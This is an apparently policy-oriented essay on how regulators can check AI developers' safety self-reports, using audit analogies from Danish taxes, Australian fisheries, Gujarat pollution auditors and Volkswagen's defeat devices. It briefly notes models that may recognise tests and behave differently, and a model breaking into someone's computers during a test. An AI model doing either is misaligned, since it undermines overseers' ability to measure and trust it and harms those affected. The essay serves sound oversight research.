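The result also doesn't hold if the regulator can't choose to stop inspecting. Officials in England and Wales must check at least 3% of cattle holdings a year, no matter how honest they think farmers are. A developer facing a fixed inspection rate has no reason to expect fewer inspections when fines rise, so higher fines still deter it. Illinois's yearly audit will have the same advantage from 2028. An AI law that raised fines without setting a minimum inspection rate would risk losing much of the benefit.

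### Danish tax returns

Tax offices know a lot about self-reports, and Denmark's ran an experiment on them. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, describe how officials picked a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, officials sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a one in two chance of an audit.

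Danish employers, banks and others tell the tax office directly about much of the income they pay people. Auditors found that taxpayers had evaded tax on only about 0.3% of this income, compared with around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low, at about 2%, because third parties report most Danish income. Many people have both kinds of income, so the gap can't simply reflect a difference between honest and dishonest people.

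People who had been audited declared more of the income that nobody else reported the next year, and so did people who received a letter warning of an audit. Letters saying an audit was certain had more effect than letters saying there was an even chance of one. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that others also reported, where almost nothing needed correcting.

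The 40% is probably too low, because auditors can't find all the cash that leaves no record. It also doesn't mean that 40% of AI safety results are false. Taxpayers who hide income save money immediately, whereas a developer that hides a danger from others may also be hiding it from itself. But most of a developer's test results are like the Danish income that no third party reported, since no outsider has a figure to compare them with. The closest equivalent to a Danish employer's report would be a cloud company's bill for computing time, though it would show only that a test had taken place.

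### Cameras on Australian fishing boats

Australian fishers must record in a logbook the fish they keep, the fish they throw back and any contact with protected animals. On 1 July 2015 the fisheries regulator began requiring cameras on many boats in two fisheries, one for tuna and similar fish and one that uses gillnets, mainly for gummy shark. Analysts on shore aimed to compare the footage with the logbook for 10% of each boat's hauls, and the regulator told fishers the results.

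In *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019) compared logbooks from the first two years of camera monitoring with those from the previous six years. To keep the comparison fair, they used only boats that had fished every year, 28 in the tuna fishery and 16 in the gillnet fishery.

| What fishers recorded | Six years before cameras | Two years with cameras |
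|---|---|---|
| Tuna fishery, per 1,000 hooks: | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Contacts with turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Contacts with seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| Gillnet fishery, per 1,000 metres of net: | | |
| Contacts with dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
| Contacts with seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

The figure for fish kept barely changed because officials already checked those fish when the boat landed. As with Danish wages, there was a record that the person reporting didn't control. Most of the other figures had previously come only from the fisher, and these rose sharply.

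The study did not include similar boats without cameras over the same years, so conditions at sea might have changed rather than the reporting. Emery and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely to be the whole explanation. Turtles, seabirds and dolphins breed too slowly for their numbers to have multiplied several times in two years. Earlier studies had also found heavy underreporting. In an Australian sardine fishery, for example, fishers had reported only 3.6% of the cases in which observers saw nets encircle dolphins.

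Logbooks improved while the regulator was still considering a formal scale of penalties for bad ones. Checking seems to have mattered more than having a camera on board. A trial in Palau put cameras on boats without random audits or feedback, and found no significant difference between the logbooks of boats with cameras and those without. The regulator's priorities also mattered. In the gillnet fishery, managers stressed reporting dolphins and sea lions, and six months in they told fishers they would tolerate incomplete reports of discarded fish. Reports of marine mammals rose, but reports of most discarded species did not.

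Auditing 10% of hauls works well against repeated omissions. If a fisher leaves discards off the reports for 20 hauls, there is an 88% chance that analysts will examine at least one of them. Footage also avoids the conflict of interest faced by auditors in Gujarat, India, whom factories chose and paid. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a complete log of test runs, which the developer can't edit, with officials checking a random tenth of the runs against the developer's report.

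Emery and colleagues recommend adding consequences for poor logbooks, such as a review of all the footage or a human observer at the fisher's expense. British Columbia already did this in one of its fisheries. An AI regulator could likewise make a developer pay for a review of all its transcripts if a sample contradicted its report. That would be a useful penalty in American states, where the fines are so small.

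### A discount for confession

Inspectors don't have to find everything themselves if the law gives a company a reason to tell them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much lower the penalty should be for someone who confesses.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies break a rule. Officials examine one company in ten, and the fine is $10 million, so a violator pays $1 million on average. If the law lets violators confess and pay $1 million, they are no worse off for confessing, and breaking the rule is no more attractive than before. But officials now need to examine only one in ten of the 800 companies that did not confess, so they do 80 examinations instead of 100. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

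A violator confesses if the reduced penalty *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, where *p* is the chance of an examination and *s* is the full penalty. Setting *r* equal to *p* × *s* leaves deterrence unchanged. A bigger discount would weaken deterrence, because companies could break the rule and then confess for a smaller penalty than they would expect if they stayed silent. The discount must also end once an inspector arrives, or companies would wait until then to confess.

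Reporting a test result is different because there is no fine to reduce. A developer breaks no rule by finding that its model does alarmingly well at planning a cyberattack. The developer's reason not to report the result is the delay and extra safeguards that would follow, as with Astra. The regulator can't reduce these without defeating the purpose of the test, so it can encourage honest reporting only by raising the penalty for a false report or the chance of discovering one.

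Kaplow and Shavell also assume that people know what they have done. A driver who hits somebody usually knows it, and leaving the scene is itself a crime. A developer that tested its model badly may honestly believe it has nothing to confess.

Part of their reasoning does apply to AI testing. In their model, officials investigate people who stay silent rather than those who confess. An AI regulator could accept alarming results in most cases, since a developer has little reason to invent them, and spend its time inspecting the reassuring ones.

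Lower penalties for self-reporting suit incidents and corrections better than test results. A developer that discovers it left nine runs out of last year's report, or that its model broke into someone's computers during a test, has a specific fault to report. Anthropic voluntarily searched its old transcripts and published what it found. If the law fined such a company as heavily as one that waited for an official to find the problem, its lawyers might well advise it not to search again.

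### Employees who report their employer

An employee can know about the nine missing runs without reading a single transcript, and even a small chance that somebody will speak up can change a developer's calculation. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a falsehood and an employee has a separate 20% chance of reporting it, the developer's chance of getting caught is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. That would be enough for a fine of $1 million a day for a year to deter a lie worth $100 million, but it would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a single $1 million fine.

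The more people know about a lie, the greater the risk that someone will report it. If each person has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 18% with ten people and 64% with fifty. These figures are rough because real employees influence one another, but a lie that needs a whole team is clearly riskier than one a single manager can tell by choosing which score to report.

Theranos, an American blood-testing company, shows how a tip and an inspection can work together. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, complained to federal regulators about the company's testing, including its practice of discarding unwelcome results from quality checks. Inspectors visited that autumn and found faults serious enough to endanger patients. In 2016 the regulator revoked the laboratory's certificate. The inspectors might not have known what to look for without Cheung's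 complaint, and their visit gave the regulator evidence beyond her account and the company's.

California's SB 53 specially protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. California's general law protects other employees if they reasonably believe the company has broken a statute, and a false statement about catastrophic risk can break SB 53. An engineer who reported that a test score was misleading would therefore not have to prove the model was dangerous.

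Illinois has similar rules, but it also has a provision that protects good-faith disclosure of any violation. The provision does not specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may cover an employee who goes to a newspaper. In Europe, the AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers, and EU law protects employees from retaliation.

California and Illinois also forbid contracts that stop employees from making protected disclosures. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

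These protections have gaps. SB 53's special protection covers only a developer's own employees, so a contractor at an outside testing firm may not have it. Protection from dismissal also does little for someone who expects no other AI company to hire them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission deals with this by paying whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois offer no such reward, and their maximum fines for a first violation would be too small to qualify for one under the commission's rule.

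## Who checks and who pays the checker

An auditor who reports a client risks losing that client, much as a whistleblower who reports an employer risks losing a job. Frontier developers already let some outsiders test their models and review their procedures, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. How far a regulator can trust these outsiders depends partly on what the developer can do to them if it dislikes their findings.

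An auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still depend on it. The developer may choose the auditor, pay the fee, decide what the audit covers, control what gets published, and end the contract. Payment attracts the most suspicion. The Peanut Corporation of America, for example, paid the firm that rated its plant "superior". The developer's other powers can matter as much. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack to a single week, which excluded the earlier warnings. An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the developer's permission to do another evaluation the next year.

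### Checking promises and checking models

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own procedures and the law, while a technical evaluation tests whether the model is dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes the same distinction, contrasting an audit of whether a lab kept its promises with a crash test of the product.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a test of 100 dangerous tasks once before release, and to add safeguards if the model solves 15 or more. The model solves 14. A compliance auditor would check that the developer ran the test exactly once and that the right manager approved the release, and would correctly pass the developer. A technical evaluator might give the same model better tools and more time, see it solve 25 tasks, and correctly conclude that it needs the safeguards.

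The compliance audit is still worth having. If the developer ran the test ten times and reported one run, an auditor going through its records could find the other nine, whereas an evaluator who tested the model afresh might never hear of them. But the audit is only as demanding as the framework, which the developer writes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes to hold every framework to federal minimum standards that define what is adequate, with independent checks that developers meet them. If the government chose those standards well, a compliance audit would come much closer to a judgement on safety.

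### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays an auditor comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits of the dirtier factories in 1996. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules were fairly strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an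 audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost around 40,000. At least some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to accept an auditor assigned by lottery. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the auditors whose readings differed most from the colleges' to 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half.

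Towards the end, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants in the old system, without warning their auditors. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits. The auditors had wrongly reported another 29% as within the limits. The gap was wider for dust and soot from boilers, where the auditors put 7% of readings over the limit and the colleges put 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings lay just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings, which suggests that auditors who made up figures chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

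Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement can't have come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The auditors' dust readings still bunched under the limit more than the colleges' did, which shows that some cheating survived.

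Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. The reduction came from the worst polluters and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

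The way the regulator penalised violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The same could easily happen with AI audits in a state that finds faults but rarely penalises them.

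The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call the figures far from definitive.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

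Paying auditors from a central fund would be fairly easy to adopt for AI. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of their registration schemes, and they could collect audit fees in the same way. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $50 million a year to spend on auditors.

Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer may matter even more in AI than it did in Gujarat. Suppose an audit firm has *n* clients of equal value. If it reports a serious failure, that client leaves and the firm keeps *n* − 1. If it hides the failure it keeps them all, unless the regulator finds out, with probability *p*, and strikes the firm off. Hiding the failure then leaves it with (1 − *p*) × *n* clients on average, so honesty pays only if

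*p* ≥ 1 / *n*

An audit firm with 20 clients will report honestly if the chance of being caught in a false report is at least 5%, but a firm with four clients needs a chance of at least 25%. Frontier AI has so few developers that no specialist auditor can have many clients. If the regulator assigns the auditor and the developer can't dismiss it, an honest report costs the auditor nothing, and even a small chance of being caught should be enough to keep it honest.

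The lottery transfers less well to AI. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to draw from. If only three firms were qualified, a developer could get to know all of them and offer each of them other paid work. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, and the auditor approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. An AI law that assigned auditors would therefore have to restrict what else they could sell to developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as auditors of frontier AI surely would. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but they think recent American experience shows that this is not enough without oversight.

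Measuring again is the hardest part to copy. An engineering college could return to the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later. For a technical evaluation of an AI model, the regulator would need a second team as skilled as the first, and the two might get different scores without either cheating. A compliance audit is easier to recheck because both teams would read the same records. A regulator could have a second firm redo a random fifth of each audit, if the developer had kept the records.

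### The audits in Illinois

The Illinois law addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the ban on paying by result doesn't stop it from hiring a more agreeable firm the following year. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive to please the factories that hired them, though factories there at least had to change auditors every three years.

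Lawyers have described the scope of these audits in different ways. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them as "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a technical evaluation. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute's narrower wording, which calls for an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Levi and colleagues add that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, meaning its procedures for making sure staff follow the rules. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also describes the purpose as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The narrower reading, which METR shares, fits the statute better.

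Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must show auditors unredacted versions of what it publishes. The public will see less, because the developer has to post only a "high-level summary" of the auditor's findings, within 30 days of getting the report. An auditor who criticises a company would therefore depend on that company to describe the criticism to the public, although a summary that left out a serious finding could bring legal trouble.

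MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Illinois may well need that time, since no other state has such audits to learn from. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation, which the NYU centre says industry heavily influenced.

### Licensed verifiers

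The FRONTIER Act would add a second, more ambitious check. The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed outside body that would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate.

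The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves much to the verifier's judgement. Two honest verifiers might disagree about how to weigh a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a disaster against faster medical research, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

Several provisions would help keep verifiers honest. The Commerce Department would have to determine that a verifier was independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it would have good reason to put its criticisms in writing. At least every six months, it would send its reports to the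 department and the developer at the same time, and the developer could not withhold a report. The developer would publish a redacted version, but officials could ask the department to review the redactions.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. This would make it easier to attract firms to a new and risky business, but their main incentive to assess models properly would be the threat of losing their licence.

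| | Chosen by | Paid by | Scope set by | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Court rules | Factory and regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Lottery | Central fund | Court rules | Factory and regulator |
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Statute | Developer, which publishes a summary |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | Statute and federal rules | Developer and Commerce Department, then the public in redacted form |

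The bill requires the verifier to judge whether safeguards are adequate, but doesn't expressly require it to test the model itself. The department could add that requirement when it sets minimum standards for the assessments.

The weakest point is that the developer would select its verifier, and nothing in the section on verifiers stops it from replacing one that proves too strict. However, the department could order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could have a licensed verifier prepare them. The wording doesn't limit this to the verifier that the developer hired. If officials sent a different firm to repeat a random share of the assessments, this would be similar to Gujarat's second measurements. Congress could go further and let the government assign the original verifier.

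Trahan's rewrite of the bill may change these provisions. Its full text was still not out on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under it, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would know who the evaluators were, but registration alone would not prevent a developer from choosing a lenient one.

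### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also begun to give outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

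In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. An evaluator can refuse to delay, but may find it hard to do so if it hopes to be invited back. A delay can matter a great deal if the company releases the model in the meantime.

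Both arrangements give outsiders a chance to see the discarded runs and internal doubts that are left out of model reports, but the developer still decides who comes in. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for the access it needs to do its work.

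METR's presence at both companies makes them easier to compare. It also shows how few organisations can do this work. If either company fell out with METR, it would have trouble finding an equally experienced replacement, which gives METR some bargaining power.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

Supporters of private auditors argue that these auditors have the skill and can adapt quickly. In an article on the FRONTIER Act, King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises the bill for licensing outside organisations instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. A statute that specified today's tests would probably be out of date before the first audit. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes the idea of competing organisations that can improve their methods and a government that can revoke the licence of any whose work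 proves unreliable.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful because their behavior becomes harder to understand. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, she praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The scale is useful because "audit" can mean either, and a developer that has passed only the easiest kind has an incentive not to disclose that.

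Competition also caused the problem in Gujarat, where factories could shop for an auditor and honest audit firms had to compete with ones that skipped the measurements. A licence helps only if the government is willing to withdraw it, which is difficult when there are few firms. KPMG was one of only four large accounting firms left when it admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters. US prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial if it paid $456 million and reformed. A regulator with three licensed AI verifiers might be just as reluctant to lose one.

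Supporters of government inspectors point out that an inspector has no client to lose. Representative Josh Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter most for biological and cyber weapons, where a tester may need secret information to recognise a dangerous answer. The bill Gottheimer introduced with Mike Lawler on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a similar bill in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier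 AI*.

Gottheimer's bill would give the agency 30 days to review a model and let it take 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an agency without enough testers would approve models by default. Inspectors' superiors may also want a finding softened. AP reports that President Trump sees AI as vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries, and has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

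Gujarat's experience doesn't clearly favour inspectors either. The High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Duflo and the same co-authors also ran an experiment there that doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, and reported in 2018 that compliance had risen only slightly. The extra visits were random, and inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on them than on the visits officials had planned themselves. More inspectors will therefore not help much unless they know where to look, and in AI that takes the expertise governments find hardest to recruit.

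A regulator could get most of both advantages by choosing and paying private evaluators itself, as the EU can when it appoints outside experts. The evaluators would have the necessary skill, and the developer could not cancel their contract. The regulator would still need a few capable testers of its own to repeat some of the work, because evaluators whom nobody checks can become careless even when the developer isn't paying them.

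## Repeating a model test compared with tracing a record

A second evaluator who repeats a safety test may get a different score even if both evaluators are competent and honest. Officials who recheck a cattle record rarely have this problem, for the reasons in the table.

| | Cattle movement record | AI test result |
|---|---|---|
| What an official checks | Where an animal was on a given date | What a model does, or could do, when given certain tasks |
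| Second party's record | The buyer's or seller's report of the same journey | Usually none |
| Repeatability | A recount of the herd should give the same number | Each run can give a different score |
| Dependence on the tester's effort | Low, once the keeper has gathered the cattle | High, because better tools or more attempts can raise the score |
| Reaction to being tested | None, since an ear tag has the same number during an inspection | The model may recognise the test and behave differently |
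| How long the result stays valid | Permanently, for the journey it describes | Until somebody changes the model, its safeguards or its tools |

### Two honest runs

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks and it solves 20. An inspector then gives the same model 100 other tasks of the same kind, and it solves 28. If the model has a one-in-five chance of solving any such task, the standard error of the difference between two runs is

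√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. Two honest runs will differ by less than 1.96 times this, or about 11 points, 95% of the time. The gap of 8 points is therefore no proof that the developer misreported anything. If an officer found only 20 of the 28 cattle on a herd register, the register would be wrong, and the keeper would have to account for the other eight.

With 1,000 tasks in each run, the margin falls to 3.5 points. But halving the margin requires four times as many tasks, and a single dangerous task can take a model hours.

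The margin is narrower if the inspector repeats the developer's own tasks, because a model solves some of them every time and others never. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models across 12 set-ups, running the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores in a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, solved 31.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with the 2.1 points expected if every task had been equally hard. If the same ratio held for 100 tasks, the 11-point margin would shrink to about 5, and a gap of 8 points on identical tasks would deserve an explanation.

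Some of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how freely a model chooses among likely words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word and give the same answer every time. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at zero, because servers introduce tiny rounding differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different plans. The setting can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

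The marking can vary too. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a set of tasks involving images and software tools, researchers ran two models through the whole test three times. The scores had standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. When an AI grader marked the same set of transcripts from each model three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists outside services as another source of variation, since a website that a model uses during a test may respond differently the next day.

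These figures show that the margin depends on the test and the model. An inspector should measure it by running the test several times before treating a gap as suspicious.

### How hard the tester tried

Differences in elicitation can change a score much more than chance does. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model Devstral-2 with two versions of the software that lets a model read files and run commands. It solved 63.5% of the tasks with the simpler version and 34.9% with the more complex one. Neither score was faked, but a tester who had only the more complex version would have greatly underestimated the model.

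Such gaps also arise between developers and outside testers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time or better supporting software. OpenAI had also used 180 problems and Epoch a different selection of 290, and OpenAI had changed the model between the announcement and the release. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points with that many problems.

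In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured a score of 58.9% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on a general knowledge test, compared with the 66.7% Meta had reported. They attributed the gap to prompting, since Meta's test gave the model five worked examples and theirs gave none. A compressed version of the model scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding answers the marking software couldn't read.

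In both cases the developer got the higher score, perhaps because it knew its own model better and wanted to show it at its best. In a test for danger, a higher score means the model is more dangerous. If an outsider scores higher than the developer, the developer probably didn't try hard enough or chose to report a low-scoring run. If the outsider scores lower, the developer's result still stands, because failing to bring out an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it. A regulator should usually give more weight to the higher score, after ruling out cheating and prior exposure to the answers.

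Developers themselves are sometimes unsure whether they have tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic wrote "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities" about its tests of whether a model could sabotage its users' work.

Elicitation also limits how long a score stays valid. If somebody wrote better supporting software next year, a model like Devstral-2 could go from 35% to 64% without any change to the model. A developer that had honestly reported the lower figure would then have an out-of-date safety report. A correct record that a cow left a farm on 1 June does not go out of date in this way.

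### Whether it is the same model

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version, which Meta had described as experimental and tuned for conversation, came second. The version Meta released came 32nd. The vote count was correct, but the second-place ranking was a poor guide to the released model.

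Model identity is a bigger problem when the tester buys access from a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to sell access to well-known models. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three of them in detail. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

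Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers with "fingerprints", patterns typical of particular models. Of the 24 models on sale that they checked this way, 11 failed and another three differed substantially from the official versions. They stress that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is running, but not proof. Some resold models gave less harmful answers than the official ones, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. An evaluator who tested a resold model could therefore wrongly accuse a developer of hiding a danger, or miss one that existed.

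Established companies also sell altered models. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin checked 31 commercial versions of Meta's openly available Llama models (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). They gave each service and Meta's original model the same short texts to continue, then tested statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Eleven versions failed. Each check cost less than a dollar. A provider may have a harmless reason for a difference, such as compressing the model to save money, but the user should know about the difference.

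These checks can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Honest providers choose their own temperature and standing instructions, and *CertClaim* (2026) points out that several existing checks mistake such changes for a substitution because they compare the service with only one configuration of the claimed model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) distinguishes four substitutes a provider might use, namely a smaller model of the same family, a compressed version, a retrained version and an entirely different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that a dishonest provider is hardest to detect if it substitutes a cheaper model for only a small share of requests.

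Outside auditors often have to rely on such checks because, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes, they typically see only what an ordinary customer sees. For a regulator with access to the weights, a deposited hash is much better evidence than a fingerprint, but it covers only the weights. Officials must also confirm that the public service uses those weights and find out which instructions and safeguards it uses with them.

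### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Even a test of the right product can mislead if the product behaves differently during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists the clues their software used to recognise a test, including steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running.

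Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that American carmakers had to test cars after selling them, and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither programme revealed Volkswagen's cheating, nor did Europe's system, which relied more on government testing before sale. Repeating the standard test would have produced the same low emissions reading, no matter who ran it.

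The West Virginia University researchers whose road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating also tested a BMW, which met its emissions targets. This made it hard to argue that no diesel car could meet the limits outside a laboratory. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

The agency had accused carmakers of similar tricks since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973. But it didn't announce that it would routinely screen cars for such software until September 2015, a week after it formally accused Volkswagen.

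### Pollution on unmonitored days

People can also change their behaviour when they know the testing schedule. The same agency enforces limits on fine particles in the air. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites measure only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. A monitor costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution near these sites every day, including days when the monitors were off. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% in counties that had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero in the same counties after a period of clean air. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared after a monitor was retired. It is very hard to think of a natural cause that would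 recur every six days and only near these monitors.

The monitors probably worked correctly, so an inspector who checked their readings would have found nothing wrong. The readings were unrepresentative because people acted differently on monitoring days. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely on those days to issue a public air quality warning, which asks residents and businesses to pollute less. Local governments had a reason to care about the readings because a county that fails the standard can lose federal road funding.

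Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that go offline when pollution is likely to be high. They tested more than 1,300 and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas.

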